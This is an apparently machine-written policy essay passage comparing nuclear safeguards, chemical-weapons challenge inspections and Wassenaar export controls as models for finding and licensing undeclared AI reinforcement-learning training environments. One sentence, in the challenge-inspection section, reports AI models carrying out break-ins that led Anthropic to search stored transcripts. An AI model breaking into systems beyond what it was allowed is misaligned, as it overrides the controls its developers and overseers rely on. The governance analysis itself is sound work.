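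The first inspectors to reach Tarmiya, in May, found wrecked buildings and no equipment. But the site had a huge electricity supply and many identical distribution cabinets, which did not fit Iraq's claim that it was a transformer factory. Soon afterwards, reconnaissance photographs showed Iraqis digging up disc-shaped objects near Tuwaitha, and experts who had worked on the wartime American bomb studied pictures of Tarmiya. The discs were magnets for calutrons, machines that separate uranium isotopes. A second team arrived unannounced at a military camp, where two members climbed a water tower and saw a convoy of nearly a hundred vehicles carrying the equipment away.

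On 7 July 1991 Iraq admitted to working on three methods of enrichment. Its declarations also revealed nearly 400 tonnes of natural uranium that it had never reported, equal to 40 of the IAEA's significant quantities. Twenty years of material accounting had not revealed any of it. However, the inspectors had the backing of a Security Council resolution and were dealing with a defeated government, and few inspectors will ever have as much power.

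### North Korea's refusal

The IAEA already had one legal tool for undeclared sites. Under an ordinary safeguards agreement, it could request a special inspection of additional places if it thought the state's information was inadequate. North Korea was the test case.

In its first declaration, in 1992, North Korea reported separating about 90 grams of plutonium in a single operation in 1990. Inspectors wiped surfaces at the plant and sent the wipes to laboratories. Plutonium-241 turns into americium-241 at a known rate, and chemical separation removes the americium, so the amount of americium in a speck of plutonium shows roughly how long ago it was separated. The specks had different ages, so North Korea had separated plutonium more often than it had declared. American satellite photographs also showed two nearby sites that looked like stores for the waste.

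In February 1993 the IAEA requested a special inspection of both places. North Korea refused, saying that they were military sites, and never let the inspectors in. In March it announced that it would leave the treaty. The only special inspection the IAEA is known to have carried out was in Romania in 1992, at the Romanian government's request.

The laboratory work had succeeded, but the right of access had failed. South Africa, which gave up its nuclear weapons and joined the treaty in 1991, was a much easier case. The IAEA's members asked the agency to check that South Africa's declaration was correct and complete, and the government wanted the check to succeed.

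### What the Additional Protocol changed

These cases led the IAEA's board to approve the Model Additional Protocol in 1997. *States' Obligations Under Additional Protocols to IAEA Comprehensive Safeguards Agreements* (Kerr and Nikitin, 2017), a report to the US Congress, explains that besides the activities and exports in the protocol's two annexes, a state must describe the use and contents of every building on a nuclear site, its research on the nuclear fuel cycle, its uranium mines and its plans for the next ten years. Under these rules, Iraq would have had to describe the other three-quarters of Tuwaitha, and inspectors could have compared the rooms there with their descriptions.

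Visits beyond ordinary inspections are called complementary access. According to Rosenthal, Saum-Manning and Houck (2010), in *Review of the Negotiation of the Model Protocol Additional to the Agreement(s)*, the negotiators disagreed about what should justify these visits. Japan, Brazil and others wanted inspectors to have a question or an inconsistency to resolve before each visit. Other states replied that this requirement would defeat the purpose at sites that already had nuclear material, where Iraq had hidden part of its programme. A speaker in *Experiences in Iraq, South Africa and DPRK*, a training dialogue from the American government laboratory PNNL, similarly says that no reform made sense without strong assurance about places the agency already knew.

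The final text grants more access where the state has already declared something:

- On a nuclear site, or at another place where the state has declared nuclear material, inspectors may pick any spot and need no suspicion.
- At other declared places, such as a factory for centrifuge parts, they need a question or an inconsistency to resolve.
- At a place the state has never mentioned, they may at first only take environmental samples, such as wipes and soil. If the results don't settle the question, they may look around and use radiation detectors.

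Inspectors must normally give 24 hours' notice in writing, with reasons. If they are already on the site for another visit, two hours is enough, or less in circumstances that the agency judges exceptional. Egypt and Syria had asked for at least 48 hours everywhere. IAEA staff answered that in field trials at sites they were already visiting, they had reached the place they wanted to see within 15 minutes in 34 of 35 attempts. Rosenthal and colleagues also conclude from the records that the agency can base the question that justifies a visit on any information available to it, which would include satellite photographs and tips from other governments.

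Germany objected that nobody can determine the absence of something. The IAEA's staff replied that they did not claim to do so for a whole country, but that it should be possible at a specific location. When a state has followed the protocol faithfully, the agency goes further and draws a "broader conclusion" that it has found no indication of undeclared material or activities. It reached this conclusion for nine states for 2001 and, according to Hiroshima for Peace's *IAEA Safeguards Applied to the NPT NNWS*, for 72 at the end of 2020. Building that much confidence took a long time, even though nuclear material leaves traces.

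### Dair Alzour

In September 2007, Israeli aircraft destroyed a building at Dair Alzour, in eastern Syria. The following April, the United States said the building had been a nearly finished nuclear reactor, built with North Korean help. Syria hadn't accepted the Additional Protocol, but it had an ordinary safeguards agreement, and under the modified Code 3.1 it should have told the IAEA as soon as it decided to build a reactor.

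Syria cleared the ruins and let inspectors visit once, in June 2008. Their samples contained particles of processed natural uranium, which Syria blamed on Israeli munitions. It refused a second visit and kept the inspectors out of three other places that might have been connected. In May 2011 the IAEA concluded that the building was very likely a reactor, and its board then reported Syria to the Security Council. The agency never requested a special inspection, perhaps because the one in North Korea had ended badly. Inspectors finally sampled the three other places in 2024, 17 years after the bombing, and found a significant number of uranium particles at one of them.

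Both cases depended on uranium or plutonium dust that stayed where it was for years. RL environments leave nothing comparable behind. An inspector who arrived at a developer's offices 17 years later would probably find that the computers had been replaced or that another company had moved in.

### How a challenge inspection works

The Chemical Weapons Convention goes further than the Additional Protocol. Article IX, *Consultations, Cooperation and Fact-Finding*, allows any member to request a challenge inspection of any place, declared or not, in another member's territory or under that member's control. The IAEA's advisers considered borrowing the procedure in 1993.

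The requesting state sends its request to the OPCW's director-general and its Executive Council at the same time. The request must name the suspected breach and include the information behind the suspicion. The director-general checks that the request is complete but cannot reject it on its merits. The inspection goes ahead unless the Council votes to stop it because it considers the request frivolous, abusive or clearly outside the treaty. Stopping it takes a three-quarters majority of all the Council's members, or 31 of 41, and neither the requesting state nor the accused state may take part in the decision.

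The rest of the timetable is in the Chemical Weapons Convention's *Challenge Inspections Pursuant to Article IX*, a part of its verification annex.

| Step | Time limit |
|---|---|
| Director-general acknowledges the request | 1 hour after receiving it |
| Council may vote to stop the inspection | 12 hours after receiving the request |
| Director-general tells the host which site | At least 12 hours before inspectors reach the border or airport |
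| Host starts recording vehicles that leave the site | 12 hours after they arrive in the country |
| Host accepts the requested perimeter or proposes another | 24 hours after they arrive |
| Host brings inspectors to the perimeter | 36 hours after they arrive |
| Host's perimeter becomes final if there is no agreement | 72 hours after they reach the site |
| Host gives access inside the perimeter | 108 hours after they arrive in the country |
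| Inspection ends, unless the host agrees to extend it | 84 hours |
| Host receives the draft final report | 20 days after the inspection |

The requesting state draws the perimeter, which must run at least 10 metres outside any building. The host can delay the inspectors by proposing a different line, but that line has to enclose the whole of the requested area. While the two sides argue, inspectors may take air, soil and wipe samples in a band up to 50 metres wide outside the line. They may also check vehicles leaving the site, but may not search departing people or private cars.

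A host that uses every allowance can keep inspectors outside the buildings for 120 hours after learning which site they want (12 hours' notice, then 108 hours after they land). That is tolerable for nerve agents, because making them usually leaves traces in a plant's drains and soil. In the same five days a developer could finish two training runs like Prime Intellect's, and inspectors would learn nothing about its files from a log of lorries at the gate. An AI version of the procedure would need to require developers to preserve logs, checkpoints and task files from the minute the notice arrived. This should be feasible, since Anthropic searched about 481 million stored transcripts after break-ins by its models.

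### Why no member has asked for one

No member is known to have requested a challenge inspection since the Convention came into force in 1997. Governments rarely explain why they have not acted, so the evidence for each possible reason is indirect.

One reason is the fear of accusing a state, searching and finding nothing. The best evidence comes from the summer of 1993, before the Convention took effect, when the United States said that a Chinese container ship, the Yinhe, was taking chemical weapons ingredients to Iran, including thiodiglycol. After weeks of argument, inspectors searched the ship in a Saudi port and found none. China demanded an apology, and the episode became a lasting grievance. A challenge inspection that found nothing could cause similar resentment. The Council must also review afterwards whether the requesting state abused its right to ask for the inspection and, if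 so, consider whether that state should pay some of the cost.

Political risk may deter a state from requesting an inspection even when its suspicion is correct. A request is a formal accusation, it reveals information that may expose an intelligence source, and the accused state can respond with a request of its own. North Korea's reaction in 1993 shows how badly a government may take such a demand. But fear of offending Syria can't explain why the United States, Britain and France didn't request an inspection there, since they bombed three Syrian sites in April 2018 after a chemical attack. *Requesting a Challenge Inspection Against Syria Under the Chemical Weapons Convention* (2019) argues that they should have requested an inspection instead. They may have doubted that inspectors would find anything, or wanted to punish Syria for the attack.

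Article IX also asks states to try consultation, whenever possible, before requesting a challenge inspection, and a state that receives a question must answer within ten days. In October 2021, 45 members used this procedure to question Russia about the poisoning of the opposition politician Alexei Navalny with a Novichok agent. Russia responded with its own questions, and no state requested a challenge inspection. Consultation probably explains some of why challenge inspections have gone unused, particularly where the answers were satisfactory and stayed private, but it doesn't explain cases like Navalny's.

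The most flattering explanation for why challenge inspections have gone unused is deterrence. Gade (2013), a former chief inspector at the OPCW, considers them the most significant aspect of the Convention, and a state might well decide against a secret plant because inspectors could arrive on 12 hours' notice. This is almost impossible to test, because the procedure would go unused whether it deterred everybody or everybody had given up on it. Deterrence didn't work on Syria, which OPCW investigators blamed for chemical attacks after it had joined the Convention.

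Fear of a failed search seems the best supported of the four, and it would be worse for software, where there is so little to find. A state may also ask in advance whether the OPCW's staff are ready to act, and they could well not be, because operations are on hold from December 2026 for lack of money.

IAEA inspectors, by contrast, use complementary access every year. The agency's own staff start the process, the stated reason can be as minor as an inconsistency in a form, and nobody is embarrassed if the inspectors find nothing. A regulator looking for undeclared environments would do better with many small visits that its own staff can order than with one procedure that is too drastic to use.

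### Managed access and trade secrets

Companies would worry about inspectors who can ask to see anything, so both regimes allow managed access, under which the host may hide anything unrelated to the inspectors' question. During a challenge inspection, the host may remove papers from offices, cover equipment, log off computers, and limit sample analysis to checking for scheduled chemicals or their breakdown products. It may ask the inspectors to choose a certain number of buildings at random instead of seeing them all, and in exceptional cases it may admit only one inspector to a room. In return, it must make every reasonable effort to show that whatever it has covered isn't connected with the suspected breach, for example by lifting part of a cover.

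The nuclear negotiators argued over which reasons for restricting inspectors' access should count. Germany wanted to protect classified information, especially centrifuge designs. The Netherlands objected that a state could then classify whatever it liked. The final protocol allows managed access only to protect information that would help others build weapons, to meet safety and physical protection requirements, or to protect commercial secrets. Even then, managed access must not stop the agency from gaining credible assurance that nothing undeclared is there.

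Commercial secrecy matters a good deal for training environments, because labs pay roughly four to five times the ordinary price for exclusive use. At the top of the price range given earlier, the spreadsheet clone and its 200 tasks cost $420,000. Exclusive use would cost about $1.7 million to $2.1 million, so the lab would pay well over $1 million extra to keep the package from its competitors. Someone could copy the tasks from an inspector's laptop in seconds, and if they leaked, the lab would lose the exclusivity it had paid for.

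Some of the chemical measures would be useless here, such as letting a company log off its computers. That works at a chemical plant because the evidence is in the pipes and tanks, but a developer's evidence is on its computers. The rule that limits sample analysis to presence or absence is a much better model. The inspector and the developer could agree on a program, read its code together and run it on the developer's machines. For each task, the program would report only the tools, the longest attempt allowed and whether there was a network connection. The inspector would not see the workbook or the grader, but would learn whether any undeclared task ran beyond 100 steps.

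The program's report wouldn't reveal a faulty grader. To find one, a single inspector could read a few randomly chosen tasks in full on the developer's screen, without taking copies, much as a single inspector may enter a sensitive room. The Convention also forbids inspectors from keeping material that turns out to be irrelevant, and it lets the host mark confidential passages in the draft report before other states see it.

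Managed access protects the contents of an environment better than it protects a lab's plans. If 4,000 of a lab's 5,000 new tasks are about bookkeeping, the inspector learns what the lab intends to sell next year. The lab can't hide this from someone whose job is to find out what it is training the model to do. The regulator would need strict rules on what its inspectors may say and whom they may work for afterwards.

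### What could prompt a search

No one seems to have published a procedure for finding undeclared RL environments, so any list of warning signs has to come from the older regimes and from how training works. At least five kinds of evidence could prompt a question.

The closest equivalent to Tarmiya's oversized electricity supply is a block of chip-hours that a developer's declared runs don't account for. Under the scheme that Baker and colleagues propose, states would check that operators of known data centers can account for how their chips were used, and that nobody has hidden data centers. Small runs would be hard to spot this way. Prime Intellect's run took about 2,300 chip-hours, less than 1% of the 240,000 that a company with 10,000 chips has every day, and idle chips or failed jobs would easily explain a gap that small.

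RL has a more distinctive pattern, because ordinary servers have to start and reset thousands of copies of the environment while the chips are working. But software companies do much the same when they test code, as do labs when they run benchmarks. Computing records are therefore useful for deciding whom to ask, but they are weak evidence of a breach.

Vendor contracts are more specific. Suppose a developer has declared only tasks whose answer is a single formula, and a vendor's books show that it bought 5,000 tasks that each take a week of bookkeeping. An inconsistency like this would justify a visit under the Additional Protocol. Iraq's suppliers could have provided a similar clue, since some of its unreported uranium came from Brazil, Niger and Portugal. The developer may have bought the tasks only for testing or never used them, but its training logs should show whether it trained on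 them. Contracts that match the declaration are weak evidence that it is complete, because labs build so much in-house.

An inspector can compare the hashes of a developer's stored container images with those of known environments, and a hosting company such as Prime Intellect may have records of which account downloaded what and when. A match is close to certain proof that the developer had the files, but it is weak evidence of agentic training because engineers download the same images to test software. A newly written environment wouldn't match anything, so this check would work best for environments that many companies use.

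Reports from staff could reveal environments that leave no trace outside the company. Baker and colleagues caution that how well a whistleblower programme works depends on how many people know a secret and how loyal they are. They also suggest interviewing staff, since people who are hiding something may give inconsistent answers. A report can be mistaken or malicious, and a contractor at a vendor may not know how the customer used a task. But a report that names a project, a server and a date is easy to check, which probably makes it the most valuable of the five signals.

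The last signal is in the model itself, which might have skills that its declared training doesn't explain, just as North Korea's plutonium had the wrong ages for its declared history. Suppose a developer starts from a public model that completes 10% of a set of 88 long bookkeeping tasks. The developer declares only training on single formulas, but the finished model completes 60%. With 88 tasks, the margin of error on the 60% is about 10 percentage points either way, so the improvement is too large to be luck.

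The improvement could still have an innocent cause. Skill at formulas may carry over to bookkeeping, or the developer may have given the model better tools or trained it on worked examples from a stronger model. Nobody can calculate how much skill at bookkeeping a given set of formula tasks should produce, whereas physicists know exactly how fast plutonium-241 decays. The test would be stronger if inspectors compared many developers with similar declared training and questioned any outlier. The improvement is also one of the few signals left after the files are gone.

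None of these signals would be reliable alone. Suppose 5 of 100 developers have undeclared environments, and a signal flags 80% of them but also 20% of the honest ones. It would flag 4 guilty developers and 19 honest ones, so only about 17% of those flagged would be guilty. If the regulator acted only when a second, independent signal of the same quality agreed, about 3 guilty developers and 4 honest ones would remain, so roughly 46% would be guilty. These numbers are invented, and real signals wouldn't be fully independent, but they show why a regulator should question a flagged developer before searching it.

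The older regimes suggest a sensible order for those steps. A regulator could begin with a written question and an order to preserve records, then run an agreed program over the stored tasks and logs, and visit only if inconsistencies remained. The Convention allows ten days for an answer, but a developer that already has the logs should need only a day or two. If the developer refused, the regulator could treat the refusal as itself a breach. Baker and colleagues point out that nuclear non-proliferation already works this way, with a refusal to cooperate taken as a sign of a real violation.

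## Export controls on software that anyone can copy

The Wassenaar Arrangement would give a regulator none of those powers. It has no inspectors, nobody has to report what they hold, and its rules apply only when an item leaves a country. It is still worth studying because its members have twice tried to control software that anyone could copy: encryption in the 1990s and hacking tools since 2013. In 2025 the United States also briefly tried to control the weights of AI models.

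### What a licence covers

Suppose the Wassenaar dual-use list had an entry for environments with very long tasks, and a vendor in California wanted to sell the spreadsheet clone to a lab in Singapore. The vendor would check its product against the entry and apply to the US Commerce Department for a licence, naming the buyer and the intended use. Officials would approve the sale, refuse it or attach conditions. Hinck (2018) stresses in *Wassenaar Export Controls on Surveillance Tools* that an export control requires exporters to ask permission but doesn't ban the export.

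The same vendor could sell the clone to a lab in its own country without a licence. A lab that built its own clone and trained on it domestically wouldn't need one either. A government therefore can't use export controls to find out which of its own companies are training autonomous agents. One exception is that under US rules, showing controlled source code to a foreign employee can count as an export, even within the same office. An AI lab with engineers from 30 countries might need licences for its own staff.

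Under the founding document of the Wassenaar Arrangement, each member state alone decides whether to allow or refuse a transfer. A state that refuses a sale to a non-member tells the others, preferably within 30 days, but they may still approve the same sale. Ruohonen and Kimppa (2019), in *Updating the Wassenaar Debate Once Again*, contrast this with the stricter Cold War body, which formally reviewed members' sales in advance. Pyetranker (2015), in *An Umbrella in a Hurricane*, lists the lack of a rule against such undercutting among his reasons for expecting the 2013 controls on hacking tools to be irrelevant. If Germany refused a licence for a spreadsheet clone, another member could let its own vendor fill the order. China isn't a member, so a Chinese vendor could fill it whatever the members had agreed.

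The lists also leave out a great deal of software. Under the General Software Note in the Wassenaar Arrangement's *List of Dual-Use Goods and Technologies and Munitions List* (2022), the controls don't cover programs on general retail sale that buyers can install without much help, or software "in the public domain", which here means software made available without restrictions on passing it on. An open-source program that anyone may redistribute counts as public domain even if its author still holds the copyright. The exemption for basic scientific research applies only to technology, which in these rules means technical information and not software.

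These exclusions make practical sense, since a licence is pointless for a file that anyone can already download. Oddly, they also mean that the owner of a controlled program can usually free it from control by publishing it, unless another law forbids publication.

### Encryption in the 1990s

According to New America's *Lessons From the Crypto Wars*, the United States classed encryption tools as munitions until 1996 and strictly limited what companies could export. The National Research Council's *Cryptography's Role in Securing the Information Society* (1996) describes the conflict behind these controls. Intelligence agencies wanted to keep reading foreign messages, while American businesses wanted to protect their own information and sell secure products abroad.

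The limits mostly concerned encryption key length, because each extra bit doubles the number of keys an eavesdropper has to try. A computer testing a billion keys a second needs about 18 minutes to try every 40-bit key, 2.3 years for 56 bits and 585 years for 64 bits. For much of the 1990s, officials readily approved mass-market software only if its keys were 40 bits or shorter. Netscape, which made the leading web browser, therefore shipped a 128-bit version to Americans and a 40-bit version to everyone else. In 1995 a researcher in France broke one of the 40-bit keys in about eight days, using spare time on his laboratory's computers.

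The controls were less effective against people who gave software away. Phil Zimmermann released PGP, a free program for encrypting email, in 1991, and copies were soon abroad. The FBI investigated him from 1993 to 1996 for exporting munitions without a licence (Bratus, Capelis and colleagues, 2014, *Why Wassenaar Arrangement's Definitions of Intrusion Software and Controlled Items Put Security*), but prosecutors never charged him. Because the rules covered code on a disk but not code in a printed book, PGP's publishers printed the source code, and volunteers in Europe scanned the pages to rebuild the program legally outside the United States.

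As a graduate student at Berkeley, Daniel Bernstein wrote an encryption program called Snuffle, and the State Department told him he needed a licence to publish it. He sued in 1995. On 25 August 1997 Judge Marilyn Patel ruled that the encryption rules were an unconstitutional prior restraint, meaning a requirement to get the government's permission before speaking. According to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Bernstein v. U.S. Department of Justice*, she barred officials from enforcing them against him or anyone else who wanted to use, discuss or publish his program, but suspended her order two weeks later while the government appealed.

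A Ninth Circuit panel upheld the ruling on 6 May 1999. On 30 September the court ordered a rehearing before a larger panel and withdrew the May opinion (*Bernstein v. United States Department of Justice*, 1999). The government relaxed its rules before the rehearing, and the court never decided the question. A different appeals court held in 2000 that source code is a form of protected speech, but that doesn't settle when the government may require a licence for it. Bernstein's case therefore doesn't establish that the United States can't license the publication of code, though people often cite it as proof.

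In December 1998 Wassenaar's members agreed to exempt from control encryption products with keys of up to 56 bits and mass-market software with keys of up to 64 bits. Five months earlier the Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital-rights group, had used a machine costing less than $250,000 to find a 56-bit key in 56 hours. Finding a 64-bit key takes 256 times as much work, or about 20 months on the same machine.

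Officials in member countries interpreted the new line differently. According to reports from the time collected by the GNU Project, which develops free software, Finnish officials said that nothing would change for public-domain programs. Denmark's commerce ministry reportedly told an administrator to stop offering PGP for download, and Australia was reported to have rewritten the public-domain definition to prohibit exports of free encryption software.

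The European Union abolished most encryption controls among its own members in 2000, and on 14 January of that year the United States issued new rules that industry regarded as a victory, according to Diffie and Landau (2000) in *The Export of Cryptography in the 20th Century and the 21st*. Under the US rules, companies could export retail products with keys of any length after a single technical review, and anyone could post encryption source code after emailing the code's web address to the government. In December 2000 Wassenaar's members dropped the 64-bit limit for mass-market products, two years after adopting it.

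The controls probably did delay strong encryption in ordinary products, by several years in the case of browsers sold abroad. Intelligence agencies may have thought the delay worthwhile, but outsiders can't check, because the value of what the agencies read is secret. The controls also weakened security. In 2015 researchers found that many websites and browsers still accepted the weakened "export" keys, which let an attacker force a supposedly secure connection to use one. The controls constrained companies with products to ship but had little effect on individuals sharing files. Anyone who wanted strong encryption could still get it, since foreign programmers wrote their own and PGP was a free download.

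### The 2013 entry on hacking tools

The second attempt grew out of the Arab Spring of 2011, when activists discovered that repressive governments were spying on dissidents with software from Western companies. Britain and France proposed two new entries, and the members adopted both in December 2013.

One export control defines "intrusion software" as software specially designed or modified to avoid detection by monitoring tools, such as antivirus programs, or to defeat a device's protections. The software must also extract or change data, change how a program normally runs so that it follows outside instructions, or both. Debuggers, reverse-engineering tools and copyright-protection software are exempt.

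In its 2013 wording, the entry controlled systems and software specially designed to generate, operate, deliver or communicate with intrusion software, and technology for developing intrusion software. The intrusion software itself needs no licence. If a journalist in Cairo found a program hidden on her phone that was copying her messages, she could send a copy of it to an analyst in Toronto without a licence. The company that sold the police a console for building the program, planting it and reading the results would need one. The entry apparently defines intrusion software separately from the items it controls so that malware researchers can exchange samples freely.

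The companion entry, on systems for monitoring internet traffic, is much narrower. It covers only products that inspect, extract and index traffic on a national-scale network and are specially designed to search that data for named individuals and map their relationships. Because a product must have all of these features to be covered, the entry is easy to avoid. Systems designed for marketing are exempt. Most of the later objections concerned intrusion software.

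Bratus and colleagues argued that the two-step definition fails because it describes techniques rather than harmful uses. Changing the normal running of a program is routine in software engineering. Microsoft's Detours library does this, and developers use it to repair, monitor and debug software. BlackICE, the first personal firewall for Windows, installed itself the same way. Because the definition covers such ordinary software, the second step controls the tools for building it. Researchers also make progress by automating their work, for example with programs that find a flaw and then write an exploit (code that takes advantage of the flaw) to show how serious it is. Those programs generate intrusion software, so the entry covers them even though it doesn't cover the exploits they produce.

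Bratus and colleagues suggested controlling exfiltration software instead, meaning software that sends data out of a computer without the informed permission of the computer's owner, user or administrator. This definition targets what spyware does to its victim and would spare both Detours and BlackICE. However, it accepts an administrator's permission, so a government that administered its employees' phones could apparently consent to spying on them. It would still be better than the definition members adopted, because ordinary tools rarely need to send out somebody's data in secret.

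### The American draft and the 2017 repair

EU controls based on the 2013 text took effect at the end of 2014. The United States doesn't adopt Wassenaar changes automatically, and in May 2015 the Commerce Department published a draft rule for comment. Lichtenbaum, Addis and Hindin describe the reaction in *Cyber-surveillance export control reform in the United States*. Under the draft, a researcher who found a flaw in a foreign company's software might have needed a licence to tell the company, and the victim of an attack might have needed one to send an infected computer to a specialist abroad.

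The American draft also went beyond the Wassenaar text. Hinck reports that it withdrew the usual exemptions for commercially available software and offered no exception for security research. The EFF and two large security companies, Symantec and FireEye, objected to the draft. Officials published 32 answers to frequently asked questions, but the EFF thought these made the rule's scope even less clear. In March 2016 the Commerce Secretary, Penny Pritzker, wrote that the United States wouldn't implement the entry and would ask the other members to delete it.

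The other members refused to narrow the entry in December 2016 but agreed to amend it a year later. They changed the phrase about operating or communicating with intrusion software to "command and control", and they exempted software that only installs updates with the permission of a system's owner or administrator. The control on technology no longer applies to "vulnerability disclosure", which means identifying, reporting or analysing a flaw with the people responsible for fixing it, or to "cyber incident response", which means exchanging necessary information about an attack with the people dealing with it.

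The new exemptions depend on the purpose of the export. A researcher in Texas can now send a phone maker in Seoul the details of a flaw, including how to exploit it, so the company can repair it. If she sells the same details to a broker in Seoul who deals in secret flaws, the exemption doesn't apply. Under a note to the exemptions, each government can still check that people who claim them qualify. Hinck thought it unclear whether the change helped legitimate security tools that serve neither exempt purpose. In October 2018, the Commerce Department's own list still omitted the entry.

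The department adopted the controls in an October 2021 rule that took effect in March 2022, more than eight years after the members agreed the original entry. An exception in the rule lets companies export hacking and surveillance tools to most countries without applying for a licence. It excludes sales to governments in countries of concern to the United States, with some allowances, and doesn't apply if the seller has reason to know that the buyer will break into systems without their owners' permission. American security companies could probably accept the rule, because most of their customers were already outside the restricted groups.

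### What happened to vendors and researchers

Nobody seems to have measured how the 2013 entry affected the spyware trade, and the evidence consists of cases of individual companies. The quickest to respond was VUPEN, a French firm that sold exploits for undisclosed flaws. It announced that it would supply only approved government agencies in approved countries, according to Just Security's *Changes to Export Control Arrangement Apply to Computer Exploits and More*. In 2015 VUPEN's founder started a similar business, Zerodium, in the United States, which hadn't yet adopted the controls. The rules may not have influenced his choice, but it shows how easily a trade in files and expertise can move.

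Hacking Team, a company in Milan, sold police forces a system for taking over phones and computers. In 2015 Italy gave it a general licence covering more than 40 countries. That July somebody stole and published the company's internal emails, which revealed earlier sales to Sudan, among others. The Italian government revoked the general licence in 2016, and the company then had to apply separately for each sale outside the EU. Export controls gave Italy the power to act, but much of the information came from the stolen emails. The business continued under a new owner, who renamed it Memento Labs in 2019, and in 2025 the security firm Kaspersky identified its spyware in attacks on targets in Russia and Belarus.

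The German government said it had granted no licence for FinFisher, spyware from a Munich company, since the EU controls took effect. But in 2017 researchers found FinFisher on a website aimed at Turkish opposition supporters. Prosecutors searched the company's offices in 2020, and in 2023 they charged four former managers with selling the software to Turkey without a licence. The company had filed for insolvency in 2022. The charges are the strongest evidence that the control mattered, because they depended on the duty to obtain a licence. However, the case took years and depended on somebody finding the spyware in use.

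The effect on researchers is clearest in Japan, which had adopted the 2013 wording. In 2015 HP withdrew its sponsorship of a contest in Tokyo where researchers break into phones for prizes, and blamed the complexity of the licensing rules. The contest existed to get flaws fixed, so this was the kind of harm critics had predicted. The public-domain exclusion didn't apply, because organisers have to keep a flaw secret until the manufacturer has repaired it.

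### Closed model weights

In January 2025 the US Commerce Department issued a rule, mainly about AI chips, that also required a licence to export the weights of some AI models. The licence requirement covered models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, unless the developer had published the weights. It also exempted any closed model less powerful than the most advanced open-weight one, so each more powerful open-weight release would have narrowed the control. Companies based in the United States and 18 allied countries had broad exemptions.

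The exemption for open weights follows the same reasoning as the public-domain exclusion and has the same weakness. A developer could avoid needing a licence by releasing the model to everyone, including the people the licence was meant to exclude. A company that has spent hundreds of millions of dollars on a model has a strong commercial reason not to do that, but a vendor whose training environment will soon be out of date may not.

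On 13 May 2025, two days before companies had to start complying with most of the rule, the department announced that it would rescind the rule and not enforce it in the meantime, so the control on weights was never tested. The department said the rule would have stifled innovation and burdened companies. No licence requirement for weights appears to have replaced it, and the US government has concentrated on chips and access to them.

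The rule would have missed most cheap agentic training in any case. Prime Intellect's two-day run was less than 1/12,000 of the threshold, and it started from a model whose weights were already public. Weights are also easier to control than environments, because few people hold a frontier model's weights and the owners want to keep them secret, while environment vendors make their money by delivering copies.

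### Public collections of environments

Prime Intellect's collection of 365,000 tasks is one of several that are public. In October 2025, Meta and Hugging Face, a site where developers share models and data, launched OpenEnv, a common format for environments with a public hub for posting them. OpenReward, from the start-up General Reasoning, hosts environments that a developer's training program can call over the internet. If members of the Wassenaar Arrangement added an entry for environments with long tasks, whether a licence was needed would depend on how the environment reached its user.

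| Transfer | Licence with the public-domain exclusion | Licence without it |
|---|---|---|
| A company posts a task set that anyone may download and pass on | No | Yes |
| A researcher in Paris emails an unpublished task to a colleague in São Paulo | Yes | Yes |
| A vendor in California sells a private spreadsheet clone to a lab in Singapore | Yes | Yes |
| A lab in Singapore trains on an environment that stays on a Californian server | Probably not | Probably not |
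| A lab builds its own tasks and trains on them at home | No | No |

The first row includes most of what an outsider can see, so the exclusion would exempt nearly all of it from control. The fourth row is a gap under either rule because the lab's model sends its actions to California and receives results and scores, but the files never leave. US officials have generally treated the use of software on a remote server as a service, not an export of the software, so Washington needed separate measures for rented chips.

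There is a serious argument for dropping the exclusion. Prime Intellect used a public task set and a public model to train a better software agent for under $6,000. If a government thinks autonomous agents are dangerous enough to forbid, it makes little sense to require a licence for a vendor's private clone and ignore a larger free collection. The exclusion also gives vendors a reason to publish, since one whose exclusive contract has ended could post an environment online and then send it anywhere without a licence.

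The exclusion would have perverse effects, especially for dangerous subjects. A laboratory that wrote biology tasks to test whether models can help with weapon design, and shared them privately with three trusted evaluators abroad, would need a licence for each evaluator. It would need none if it put the tasks on a public website. The phone-hacking contest in Tokyo had a similar problem. Researchers also keep ordinary benchmarks private to stop developers from training on the answers, so the exclusion would put the heaviest burden on people with good reasons for secrecy.

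The argument against dropping the exclusion is that a licence names a recipient and a public posting does not. Officials could either refuse all postings or approve them for the whole world. The rule would in effect require permission to publish, which Bernstein objected to, and American courts might well strike it down. A rule that applied to each recipient separately would be unmanageable. If a free task set had 500 regular users abroad and its maintainers corrected a grader every month, it would need 6,000 separate approvals a year, about 15% of the roughly 40,000 export licence applications the Commerce Department handles annually. Licences that covered repeated deliveries would cut that to 500, which is still a lot of work for a project that earns no money.

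Dropping the exclusion would also do little about existing files, because people all over the world already have copies. The history of PGP suggests that they would keep sharing them, and the developers most likely to stop would be students and companies with cautious lawyers. The burden of a licensing rule depends heavily on how it is drafted. The 2015 draft led to predictions of harm, but the 2021 rule, with its broad exception, seems to have caused far less trouble.

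The intrusion-software entry shows how controls on training environments could be drafted too broadly. A regulator copying its structure might define an autonomous agent and then control software specially designed to generate one. The word "specially" would exclude Playwright, a common program for automating websites, because its developers made it for testing web pages. It wouldn't clearly exclude OpenEnv, the graders in a benchmark or the training code on a student's laptop, all of which are used both to produce agents and to study them. An exemption like the one for vulnerability disclosure could let somebody send a faulty grader to the vendor that has to fix it. Safety researchers would need another exemption for sharing environments with evaluators.

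Licensing looks more promising for the private trade. The American firms that sell data to Chinese labs have contracts and invoices, and they have a lot to lose by breaking the law. A licence requirement could slow such sales and would leave a record of who wanted to buy what. It wouldn't stop a buyer from copying the environment afterwards or ordering a similar one from a vendor in a country without the same requirement.

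For public collections, the best precedent is probably the American rule of 2000 that let people post encryption source code if they emailed the government its web address. In 2021 the Commerce Department dropped this requirement for code that uses standard encryption methods. A publisher of long-task environments could likewise send a regulator the address of each collection and the hashes of its files, which would take minutes and wouldn't delay publication. The regulator could compare those hashes with the hashes of files it finds on a developer's servers. The notices wouldn't show who had downloaded the tasks or trained on them, and publishers outside the country could ignore the rule.

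## Keeping a list current

When a publisher corrects a grader, the hash it sent to the regulator stops matching its files. A description of what to declare lasts longer than a hash, but it also goes out of date, because people invent things its drafters didn't foresee. Each of the three regimes has a procedure for changing its list, and these differ mainly in who can block a proposed change and what happens if nobody responds to it.

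### The Novichok agents

An ordinary amendment to the Chemical Weapons Convention needs votes from more than half of all members at a special conference, with none against. Every state that voted for it must then ratify it. Article XV has a simpler procedure for technical matters, including all changes to the schedules. A member sends a proposal to the OPCW's director-general, who has 60 days to assess it. Within 90 days of the proposal, the Executive Council recommends accepting or rejecting it. Members then have 90 days to object, and if nobody does, the recommendation stands. An approved change takes effect 180 days after the director-general announces it, so an unopposed proposal takes about a year. If a member objects, the proposal goes to the yearly conference of all members, which seeks consensus but can decide by a two-thirds majority.

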